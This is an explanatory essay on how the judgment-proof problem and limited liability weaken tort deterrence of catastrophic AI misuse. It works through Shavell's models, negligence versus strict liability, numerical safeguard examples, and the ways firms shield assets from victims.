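# The judgment-proof problem and limited liability as limits on deterring AI misuse

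## How liability is meant to deter, and why AI misuse tests it

The judgment-proof problem is the loss of deterrence that occurs when whoever causes a harm cannot pay for all of it. Courts can order a company to compensate the people it injures, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages a court might award. The part it could not pay does nothing to deter it. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its debts, also protects the owners' other wealth. Economists have long studied this problem in accidents. It applies to artificial intelligence because a developer's model might help an outsider carry out an attack, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, whose damages exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

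### Tort claims and the price of harm

A tort claim is a civil lawsuit in which an injured person asks a court to order the responsible party to pay money, called damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives as examples claims against the driver in a car accident, a polluter, and the manufacturer of a drug that caused an adverse reaction. The injured person doesn't need a contract with the defendant, which matters for AI because most of the people a misused model could hurt have never dealt with its developer. A customer who dislikes a product's risks can pay less for it or go elsewhere, but someone who catches a disease engineered with a model's help has no such choice. Without tort law, the developer would have little financial reason to take that person into account.

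A negative externality is a cost that one party creates and another bears. A firm that must pay damages bears that cost itself. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) applies this idea to a model that helps terrorists build a bioweapon, and argues that liability suits such risks better than a tax. A government can tax carbon because it can estimate fairly well how much a ton of emissions adds to climate damage. It is harder to estimate how much a given decision at an AI company adds to the risk of an attack, but Weil expects that courts could often trace a harm to a particular system after it happens.

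Firms make their decisions before any harm occurs, so they weigh expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay damages multiplied by the amount they would pay. To a risk-neutral firm, a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000 is equivalent to a certain bill of $10,000. If x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm an accident does, then the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. The best level of precaution minimizes this sum. More spending could usually make accidents rarer still, but the last reductions in risk can cost more than they save.

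### Strict liability and negligence

Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take the care the law requires. An example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) shows how each rule affects a party that could cause an accident costing 100. The last column assumes that courts require moderate care.

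| Care taken | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Injurer's cost under strict liability | Injurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm, while moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2. A strictly liable injurer bears the whole social cost and so chooses moderate care. An injurer under the negligence rule also chooses it, because an injurer who meets the standard owes no damages. The two rules lead to the same precautions if the injurer has the 100 to pay.

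Strict liability requires a court to measure the harm, while negligence also requires it to determine what the defendant did and what the defendant should have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for what a defendant should have done: a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of loss P times the size of the loss L. For an AI model, the evidence on B and P is mostly inside the company that built it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives this as one reason for making developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophes. Weil adds that negligence gives a company reason to adopt established safety practices but little reason to look for better ones, which is a serious gap because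 nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe.

Negligence is nonetheless the normal rule in American law. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives or keeping a tiger. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. He thinks it should remain the foundation, mainly because the maker of a general-purpose technology is never paid for much of the good it does. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one user learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer must pay for every such theft, it will make the model worse at teaching everyone. Weil's answer is to subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy to the company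 as a whole would leave it with the same reason to refuse the particular request, and he seems right on this point. His objection is weaker for a model that could design new pathogens, an ability he accepts can plausibly be called abnormally dangerous. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would match the rule to the type of harm instead of choosing one rule for the whole field.

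### Care and activity level

Care means the precautions someone takes each time they do something. Activity level means how much they do it, if at all. A driver can take care by slowing down for a bend, or lower their activity level by staying at home.

For an AI developer, care includes misuse filters, which detect dangerous requests and block or divert them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it had a less capable model answer queries on some topics. The decision to release a model concerns activity level. A developer can also choose a limited release, as Anthropic had done earlier when it restricted a powerful model to selected users, including organizations that run critical infrastructure.

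Shavell's example extends to activity levels. Suppose each outing costs 3 in moderate care and causes expected harm of 10, and a person values the first outing at 40, the second at 20 and the third at 9. The third outing should not happen, since it is worth 9 but costs society 13. Under strict liability, the person bears all 13 and stops after two. Under negligence, the person meets the standard of care by spending the 3, owes nothing for accidents and so goes out a third time. With no liability, the person would take no care and go out four times. The excess under negligence hardly matters for mowing lawns, but it matters a great deal for activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully.

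Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether releasing an AI model would escape negligence law in this way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that after a car accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth its risk to others. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's tests and filters but not the decision to release, even where the responsible course would have been to wait for better safeguards. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care, and he cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. That precedent fits a product with no acceptable use better than it fits a model that helps millions of people and carries a small chance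 of disaster. To find negligence in the second case, a jury would have to decide that the benefits were not worth the risk, and it is hard to predict how often juries would do so.

### Deterrence and compensation

Damages deter harm by giving firms a reason to prevent it, and they compensate the people who suffer it. Most lawyers regard compensation as the main purpose of tort law, but Shavell concludes that if the liability system has a real purpose today, it is to reduce risk. He reasons that accident insurance, private or public, could pay most victims about as well without a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan gives more weight than Shavell does to justice between the person harmed and the person responsible, but thinks it plausible that prevention matters far more than such justice when the risk is gigantic, as with a biological catastrophe.

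A remedy can serve one of these purposes and fail at the other. A government fund could compensate the victims of an AI-assisted attack, but it would deter nobody if the developer contributed nothing to it. A fine paid to the treasury might deter the developer but leave the victims with nothing. Weil therefore objects to using the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear power plants, as a model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense only to someone who cares mainly about compensating victims.

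Shavell expects insurance to compensate victims, but insurance relies on losses being more or less independent, an assumption he notes in his own model. Insurers can pay for car crashes because only a few policyholders crash at a time, so many premiums cover a few losses. A pandemic strikes everyone at once. After a large enough attack, both the developer and the victims' insurers could run short of money, and neither deterrence nor compensation would be fully achieved.

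### Attacker, developer and victims

Here, a misuse catastrophe means a mass-casualty or very costly attack by an outsider whom a developer's AI model materially helped. It excludes harm that a model does on its own initiative. The Future of Life Institute would count an event as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. A large developer could pay a $1 billion judgment, so for such a company the judgment-proof problem begins well above that amount.

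Such an event involves an attacker, a developer and victims who usually have no connection with either. Lawsuits over a much smaller crime already follow this pattern. In February 2026 an 18-year-old attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The News International's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge shooting victims* (2026) reported eight dead, dozens wounded and, by early September, 37 cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs in the September suits include students, teachers and a principal who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI knew from the suspect's use of ChatGPT that an attack was coming and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies the claims, according to Shannon Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put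 image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026).

The attacker is the most obviously guilty party but the least useful one to sue, because few individuals own enough to compensate even a handful of bereaved families, let alone a city. An attacker may also be dead, in prison, unidentified or abroad. If a government was behind the attack, sovereign immunity will generally shield it from suit. The threat of damages therefore does little to deter attackers, and criminal punishment does little more when they expect to die or escape. Shavell calls an accident unilateral when only the injurer's precautions affect the risk, as when an airplane crashes into a building. A misuse catastrophe comes close to this for the people harmed, who can do little to protect themselves.

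That leaves the developer, which has assets and a known address and controls both the filters and the release. Many people resist making it pay. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a forum post that defends holding manufacturers liable for misuse, answers a commenter who thought it was not the manufacturer's job to make cars, ladders or knives safe against misuse. OpenAI made a narrower argument in court when it was sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer that wins on such grounds pays nothing, whatever its wealth, so the judgment-proof problem concerns only developers that lose.

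### The central argument

The case against relying on liability to prevent misuse catastrophes runs as follows.

1. Liability deters a developer through the payments it expects to make.
2. Those payments cannot exceed the developer's assets, which set an asset cap: the most it can be made to pay, whatever the size of the harm.
3. A misuse catastrophe can do more harm than the developer's assets would cover.
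4. The developer's owners can lose only their equity, the value of their shares, so they do not make up the difference.
5. Deterrence therefore stops growing once the harm reaches the cap.

Weil illustrates the conclusion with an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent an even higher death toll. Liability still gives a developer that could lose everything it owns a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. But a precaution that cut the harm from ten times the developer's assets to five times would not reduce what it has to pay.

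The weakest step may be the assumption that deterrence comes from payments. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear a lawsuit's damage to their reputation more than the award. But a company's reputation is part of its value, so shareholders still cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Executives, however, would take their own damaged reputations to their next jobs. The limit on owners' liability is a rule that a legislature could change, while whether harms exceed assets will differ from one developer to another.

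Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If so, ordinary damages leave out most of the risk, and the cap matters far more than it would if most of the harm came from frauds and accidents that a developer could pay for. Even so, the cap is only one reason a developer might spend too little on safety. A Lawfare article proposing that AI companies share liability for catastrophes also attributes this to the race between companies and slow regulation, and larger damages would not by themselves remove either.

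## The judgment-proof problem

A person who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used this observation to model mathematically how much care people and firms, including large companies, take when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. His examples include explosions, oil spills and releases of radioactive material.

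### Shavell's model

As before, the social goal is to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and H is the fixed harm an accident does. Each extra dollar of care lowers that probability by less than the dollar before. Shavell added the constraint that the firm can pay no more than its assets, A. In the simplest version, the firm is risk-neutral, and its spending on care does not reduce the assets that victims could claim.

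After an accident, a strictly liable firm pays H if it can and otherwise hands over everything it has. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller. If A is at least as large as H, the firm's costs match society's and it takes the right amount of care. If A is smaller, the firm behaves as though an accident did only A of harm, and it takes too little.

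How far a firm underspends on care depends on the ratio of the harm, H, to its assets, A. A firm spends on care until the last dollar saves it only a dollar in expected damages. If the harm is five times the firm's assets, that last dollar prevents five dollars of expected harm. The firm therefore rejects a precaution that prevents three dollars of expected harm for every dollar spent, although society would want it. In general, a judgment-proof firm buys a precaution against accidents only if each dollar prevents at least H/A dollars of expected harm. Care falls as assets fall, and Shavell showed that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

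### The safeguard example

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody knows the true probabilities. Suppose a misuse catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.05%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion a year, so society would gain $3 billion a year after paying for the safeguard.

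Now suppose that the developer is strictly liable and has $1.5 trillion. Its expected liability is 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year, without the safeguard and $0.75 billion with it. The safeguard would cost the firm $2 billion and reduce its expected liability by only $0.75 billion, so the firm does not buy it. The safeguard prevents $2.50 of harm per dollar spent, but a firm whose assets are this far below the harm buys only precautions that prevent at least $6.67 of harm per dollar.

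A richer firm would have more to lose. The safeguard removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, so it saves a strictly liable firm 0.0005 × A each year. That saving equals the $2 billion cost when

A = $2 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $4 trillion.

A firm buys the safeguard only if it has more than $4 trillion. That threshold is well below $10 trillion only because the safeguard costs much less than the harm it prevents. If it cost $4.9 billion, still less than that harm, a firm wouldn't buy it unless it had $9.8 trillion.

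A safeguard can also prevent harms that the firm could pay for. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) extended Shavell's model to accidents of varying size, where a firm can pay in full for small accidents but not for large ones. If the safeguard also prevented $1.25 billion a year of ordinary fraud and hacking for which the developer was liable, its total saving would reach $2 billion and the firm with $1.5 trillion would be willing to buy it. This strengthens the incentive to adopt broad measures, such as better detection of malicious users. It adds little incentive to adopt a filter that only blocks requests about pathogens, because almost all the harm such a filter prevents is catastrophic.

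### Why negligence does better

Under negligence, a court would ask whether the developer should have had the safeguard. Since the safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents, suppose the answer is yes. A developer that buys it spends $2 billion a year and owes nothing if an attack happens anyway. A developer that goes without has a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything, which costs it 0.001 × A on average. The two costs are equal when

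A = $2 billion ÷ 0.001 = $2 trillion.

The threshold is half as high as under strict liability because buying the safeguard removes all of the developer's liability instead of half. The table gives the developer's expected annual cost in billions of dollars.

| Developer's assets | No safeguard, either rule | Safeguard, strict liability | Safeguard, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2 |
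| $2 trillion | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| $3 trillion | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| $4 trillion | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| $10 trillion | 10 | 7 | 2 |

A developer with $3 trillion in assets buys the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. One with $1.5 trillion does not buy it under either rule.

Shavell proved that the threshold under negligence is always lower than the harm. Under strict liability, a firm that could just pay for the harm would choose the best level of care and still face expected damages. Under negligence, the same care frees it from damages, so it strictly prefers to meet the standard. A firm with slightly less money also prefers this, as does any firm down to the threshold. Below the threshold, being negligent is cheaper, so the firm takes the same inadequate care as it would under strict liability.

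This proof relies on a negligent firm having to pay for every accident. In practice, a defendant can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, added this defense to the model and found that negligence then loses its advantage in Shavell's basic case. In the safeguard example, half of the catastrophes would happen even with the safeguard. If a negligent developer could show which ones, it would pay only for the other half, so its expected liability would be 0.0005 × A and the threshold would go back up to $4 trillion.

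Whether developers could use this defense would depend on the evidence. A developer's records might show that the safeguard would have missed every request as the attacker phrased it. If the records had disappeared, or the attacker had used several models, it might be impossible to tell whether the safeguard would have worked. The $2 trillion threshold therefore assumes that a negligent developer cannot use this defense, and the true figure could be anywhere between $2 trillion and $4 trillion.

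A court might get a developer below the threshold to take more care by setting a lower standard. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, showed that the usual standard can be so expensive that a poor firm ignores it, even though the firm would meet a cheaper one. The developer with $1.5 trillion would spend up to $1.5 billion a year to escape liability. Suppose a partial safeguard costs $1.2 billion a year and cuts the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.07%. The developer would buy it if the court accepted it as sufficient care, but would buy nothing if the court insisted on the full safeguard, leaving the risk at 0.1%.

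If the partial safeguard were the standard for every company, even a developer with $3 trillion would stop there. To prevent that, the court would have to demand more of richer companies. Ganuza and Gomez conclude that the best standard depends on how wealth is spread among the firms it covers. But a judge would find it awkward to excuse a developer from a precaution because the developer could not afford the damages for omitting it.

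### Too much activity

A judgment-proof firm also does too much of whatever creates the risk. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility weighs the plant's profits only against the chance of losing its $100 million, so it may build a plant that society would be better off without.

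The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. The developer with $1.5 trillion expects to pay $1.5 billion a year in damages if it releases the model, so it does so if the model earns more than that. The release would cost society $7 billion a year with the safeguard ($2 billion for the safeguard and $5 billion in expected harm), but it costs $10 billion because this developer leaves the safeguard out. A model that earns $3 billion a year would therefore be released even though its expected harm exceeds its earnings.

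Negligence does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Under negligence, a developer with $3 trillion buys the safeguard and releases any model that earns more than $2 billion a year. Under strict liability, it would go without the safeguard but hold back any model that earned less than $3 billion. Negligence is better for models that earn more than $3 billion, because the developer would release them under either rule and negligence makes them safer. But it is worse for models that earn between $2 billion and $3 billion, because the developer releases them and society would be better off if it did not.

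Shavell's model counts only the benefit that the firm receives. If Ramakrishnan is right about unpaid benefits, an AI model that earned its developer $3 billion might be worth far more to its users, and the activity might be worth its risks. The lack of care would still be a mistake, because the safeguard prevents more harm than it costs, however useful the AI model is. In a later article on minimum-asset and insurance requirements, Shavell (2005) traced both the lack of care and the excessive risky activity to the same shortage of assets.

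### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

The safeguard makes a catastrophe less likely, while other precautions, such as lifeboats on a ship, limit the damage once something has gone wrong. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) showed that being judgment-proof discourages precautions that limit damage more than those that prevent accidents. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If it cuts back on care and the harm rises from 120 to 240, expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but expected liability stays at 10, because the firm loses all its assets either way. If the harm stays at 120 and the probability rises to 20% instead, expected harm also doubles, but expected liability rises from 10 to 20, so the firm bears most of the increase.

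An AI developer might limit the damage from an attack by detecting it early and helping the authorities contain it. Suppose such a response program costs $2 billion a year and would cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, while the probability stays at 0.1%. Society saves $5 billion a year, as it does with the safeguard. The developer with $1.5 trillion saves nothing, since it would lose all of that money in either case, so it would refuse to pay even one dollar for the program.

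Under strict liability, the program saves a developer nothing until its assets exceed $5 trillion, and then saves it 0.1% of its assets above that amount. The developer needs $7 trillion in assets for the program to save it $2 billion, whereas the safeguard saves that much at $4 trillion.

A negligence rule works much better here. If courts treated the lack of a response program as negligent, a developer could escape all liability by paying for one, and it would do so once its assets reached $2 trillion. The causation defense would not raise this figure, because a developer liable only for the extra $5 trillion of damage would still lose everything it had. It is uncertain whether a court would expect a developer to have such a program. Containing outbreaks is normally the work of governments, and a jury might well not blame a software company for leaving it to them.

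Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found that a firm that can take both kinds of precaution may spend nothing on limiting the damage and more than the ideal amount on preventing accidents, because each accident then costs it more. This happens only if the firm's assets exceed the harm that would remain after the best efforts at containment. A developer with $1.5 trillion in assets might react this way to a $2 trillion disaster that it could contain to $1 trillion. It would spend too little on both precautions against the $10 trillion catastrophe, because even the contained harm is more than three times its assets.

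### When care costs money

Shavell treated care as effort, such as a driver's attention, which does not use up the money available to victims. He made this assumption for convenience and thought it made little difference. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that if care costs money, a potentially bankrupt firm may take too much care rather than too little.

The reason is that the firm's creditors pay for part of the care. A firm that spends x on precautions has A − x left. If an accident then bankrupts it, the victims take whatever remains, so the firm would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, showed that a dollar of care costs such a firm only 1 − p(x) dollars. At a 20% chance of an accident, it costs 80 cents. For a firm whose assets are close to the harm, this discount can outweigh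 the effect of the asset cap and lead it to take more care than society would want.

Most of an AI developer's safety measures require spending money on things such as staff, testing and computing power, so Beard's version of the model fits developers better than Shavell's. But the discount depends on the probability of an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this literature to AI developers and follows Shavell in concluding that the discount matters less the rarer the harm. In the safeguard example, the discount is 0.05% of $2 billion, or $1 million a year, which lowers the threshold under strict liability from $4 trillion to $3.998 trillion.

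The discount disappears if a statute limits the developer's liability to a fixed sum. Spending on care would not reduce that sum, so victims would not be paying for any of it. The discount also does nothing to encourage the response program. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found that firms never take too much care of the kind that only makes a disaster smaller, because an insolvent firm gets no benefit from such care to offset its cost.

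MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that when care costs money, companies take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. This is a weaker challenge to Shavell's preference for negligence than it appears, because MacMinn assumed that a negligent firm pays only for accidents that its negligence caused. With that assumption, the safeguard threshold is $4 trillion under negligence and $3.998 trillion under strict liability. The threshold is lower under strict liability because a careful firm's spending on care reduces what victims can collect from it, whereas under negligence a careful firm owes them nothing. For a catastrophe this rare, the difference is too small to matter. The assumed causation defense has a far larger effect, since it can double the threshold under negligence.

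### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person will pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk of a large one. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that some risk-averse people who could not fully pay for the harm from an accident take more care than richer people who could. In his numerical example, an accident does 10 units of harm, and people with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than people with 15.6 or more.

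Someone who could not pay damages in full stands to lose every extra dollar they have, so they take more care as they get richer. Someone who could pay in full loses the same amount however rich they are, but extra wealth makes that loss easier to bear, which can lead them to take less care.

This exception is not very reassuring about AI developers. It covers people whose assets are nearly equal to the harm, while the developer in the safeguard example could pay for only 15% of the harm. Economists also usually treat companies as risk-neutral, because shareholders can spread their money over many investments. Executives may be more cautious than shareholders if they have more than the company's current assets at stake.

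The refinements therefore matter most for accidents that are fairly likely or that a firm could almost pay for, and a misuse catastrophe is neither. Trout also reports that empirical studies of environmental liability have found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect among companies.

### The disappearing defendant

The analysis so far has assumed that victims sue and win. In *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, Summers (1983) analyzed how much care parties take when they may escape paying for accidents they cause, and reached the point about negligence before Shavell published it. Both treated defendants who cannot pay and defendants who are never caught as versions of one problem, and in Shavell's basic model the two have the same effect. A firm that can pay for only half of the harm takes the same care as a rich firm with a 50% chance of escaping liability.

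Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separated the two problems. A chance of escaping liability reduces the expected payment for every accident by the same proportion, while limited assets reduce it only for harms that exceed those assets. The difference matters for precautions like the response program. A developer with $20 trillion and a 50% chance of escaping liability would still save half of the program's reduction in expected harm, or $2.5 billion a year, so it would pay for the program. A developer with $1.5 trillion would not, even if it were certain to be held liable.

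Developers could face both problems at once. If a court would hold the developer liable only half the time, the safeguard saves the developer half as much, and both thresholds double, to $8 trillion under strict liability and $4 trillion under negligence. If the chance of being held liable falls below 40%, no developer under strict liability buys the safeguard, because even one that could pay the full $10 trillion would save less than $2 billion a year. Under negligence, the same thing happens below 20%.

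The two problems can also partly cancel out. A chance of escape reduces care, which helps if Beard's discount has led a firm to take too much. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's formula implies that, for a firm just able to pay for both the harm and the best level of care, this helps only if the chance of escape is tiny. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.05%, any chance of escape above about 0.05% would leave the firm taking too little care.

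When a firm escapes liability half the time, a court can double the damages in the cases where it is held liable. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest note that this restores the right incentive, but it works only if the firm can afford the larger sum. Doubling a $10 trillion judgment would make no difference to a developer with $1.5 trillion, because it could not pay even the original amount.

Small developers may also escape liability because they are not worth suing. Miceli and Segerson added the cost of going to court to the model and found that victims do not sue a firm whose remaining assets would not cover the legal costs. A firm whose assets start below that level has no reason to take any care. Legal costs are trivial compared with the assets of a developer worth a trillion dollars, so the decision to sue depends on whether the victims could win.

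## Limited liability and how firms put assets out of reach

Under limited liability, a company owes its own debts, including damages, and its shareholders do not. A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what it owes. Either condition can exist without the other. A sole trader, who runs a business without forming a company, owes its debts personally, so a trader who cannot pay for an accident is judgment-proof without having limited liability. A company with $1.5 trillion that causes $1 billion of harm is not judgment-proof, even though its shareholders have limited liability.

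The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point out that abolishing limited liability would raise the asset cap without removing it, because shareholders could still escape through personal bankruptcy. When a shareholder is another company, limited liability protects that parent company from its subsidiary's debts, so a large firm can choose how much of its wealth victims can reach.

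### Shares as options

Suppose a firm with assets of 100 can launch a product cautiously or hastily. A cautious launch earns 10 for certain. A hasty one earns 30 but has a 10% chance of causing 500 in harm, for which the firm is strictly liable. The last two columns show what the shareholders end up with.

| Launch | Outcome | Probability | Assets before damages | Damages owed | Limited liability | Unlimited liability |
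|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No harm | 100% | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Hasty | No harm | 90% | 130 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Hasty | Harm | 10% | 130 | 500 | 0 | −370 |
| Hasty | Average | | 130 | 50 | 117 | 80 |

Shareholders with limited liability prefer the hasty launch, which is worth 117 to them on average. With unlimited liability, it would be worth only 80 to them, which is also its value to society, and they would choose the cautious launch. The difference of 37 is the average loss that the victims bear.

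Shareholders' position is similar to holding a call option, which is a right, without any obligation, to buy something at a set price. If a firm has assets V and owes D, its shareholders receive max(V − D, 0), the same as someone with an option to buy the assets for D. If D is larger than V, they receive nothing but don't have to pay the shortfall. van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, showed that this protection from damages raises the value of a firm's shares. It also makes gambles attractive, since shareholders collect all of a larger gain but lose nothing more once the damages exceed the assets. If the hasty launch risked 5,000 of harm instead of 500, it would still be worth 117 to them.

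A wealthier firm is less tempted to launch hastily. A firm that started with 300 would have 310 after a cautious launch and an average of 297 after a hasty one, so it would be cautious, even though it still could not pay the full 500.

### Lowering the cap on purpose

Shavell's model takes a firm's assets as given, but a firm can put assets out of its victims' reach, for example by moving risky work into separate companies. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes how owners of large New York taxi fleets divided them into companies with two or three cabs each. A man permanently disabled in a 1992 accident won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000 because he could not collect. Shipping firms used the same structure. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that companies with a single ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United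 States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. They connect the rise to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for spills, but some of the rise may have happened before the act.

In the safeguard example, a developer with $5 trillion would buy the $2 billion safeguard under either liability rule. Suppose it moves its AI model into a subsidiary with $500 billion, and courts respect the separation. The safeguard now saves only $0.25 billion a year in expected liability under strict liability and $0.5 billion under negligence, so the subsidiary does not buy it, even though the group as a whole is as rich as before.

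Borrowing can also put assets out of reach, because of the order in which creditors collect from a bankrupt firm. A secured lender has a claim on a particular asset and collects from that asset before anyone else. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that under American law, accident victims rank behind secured lenders and level with general creditors, such as suppliers and unsecured lenders. Creditors of equal rank share what is left in proportion to what they are owed, and shareholders come last. If $100 million is left, and the firm owes general creditors $100 million and victims $300 million, the victims get $75 million.

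After a misuse catastrophe, victims would lose little by sharing the firm's remaining assets with general creditors. If victims had claims of $10 trillion and general creditors had claims of $100 billion, the general creditors would take about 1% of those assets. Secured loans could reduce the victims' recovery more, because secured lenders take their collateral before the rest is shared.

Che and Spier illustrate the effect with an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, the license to operate a cab. The medallion keeps its value and brings in $200 of income, but there is a 10% chance of an accident that causes $1,000 of harm. The table adds a case in which the entrepreneur borrows $500 against both the medallion and the income, and keeps the extra $200 before any accident can happen.

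| Loan | Lender's rank | Entrepreneur's average gain | Victims' average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Behind victims | $150 | $50 |
| $300 | Ahead of victims | $180 | $20 |
| $500 | Ahead of victims | $200 | $0 |

Putting the lender ahead of the victims moves $30 from the victims to the entrepreneur, but for a loan of a given size it also makes the entrepreneur more careful. A lender who is certain of repayment charges no interest in this example, so the entrepreneur has $200 to lose in an accident. A lender who ranks behind the victims charges about 11%, which leaves the entrepreneur only $167. However, the entrepreneur will borrow more than $300. With a $500 loan, the entrepreneur has nothing to lose in an accident and so no reason to take care.

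Che and Spier propose that lenders rank ahead of victims up to a set amount and behind them for anything more. They prefer this to putting victims ahead of all lenders, which would prevent excessive borrowing but raise interest rates and so weaken the incentive to take care. That drawback is smaller when accidents are less likely. If the chance were 0.1%, as in the safeguard example, the lender would need only about 0.1% in extra interest, so the case for putting victims first looks stronger for rare catastrophes than for taxis.

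A firm can also sell future income to a separate entity, or sell it equipment and rent the equipment back, so that the firm no longer owns these assets if it goes bankrupt. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 1996 that such arrangements, together with secured debt, were causing the American system for enforcing money judgments to fail. Steven Schwarcz replied that a sale only replaces the asset with cash, which victims can take. Che and Spier accept that the strategy works only if the firm then gets rid of the cash, for example by paying dividends, buying back its shares or raising salaries.

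Early dividends can lower the cap without any sale. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, any profit it keeps only adds to what its shareholders would lose. Van ’t Veld and colleagues conclude that such a firm should pay out its profits as soon as it earns them. They use this to challenge Beard's finding that a judgment-proof firm may take too much care because its victims bear part of the cost of that care. If the firm would otherwise have paid the money out as dividends, each dollar of care costs the shareholders a full dollar. The challenge applies to firms financed entirely by shares, and it matters less for a growing company that needs its profits for investment.

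The owners can even dissolve the firm before anyone sues. Hansmann and Kraakman report that state laws commonly let claimants pursue shareholders for three to five years after a firm dissolves, up to the amount the shareholders received from it. Dissolving early is therefore most useful when a firm's products cause disease decades later. It would be less useful to an AI developer if victims learned soon after an attack that its model had contributed.

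### When courts look behind the company

Courts can make a company's owners pay its liabilities, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they do so only in limited circumstances, such as fraud, a failure to observe corporate formalities, or a subsidiary that is merely its owner's "alter ego". Akey and Appel write in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2020) that a parent can normally appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its major spending and set its targets without becoming liable. Plaintiffs often argue that a parent gave its subsidiary too little money to meet likely claims, but Akey and Appel cite legal research finding that this is rarely, if ever, enough by itself. Courts are therefore more likely to hold careless or dishonest owners liable than owners who underfund a subsidiary but observe the legal formalities.

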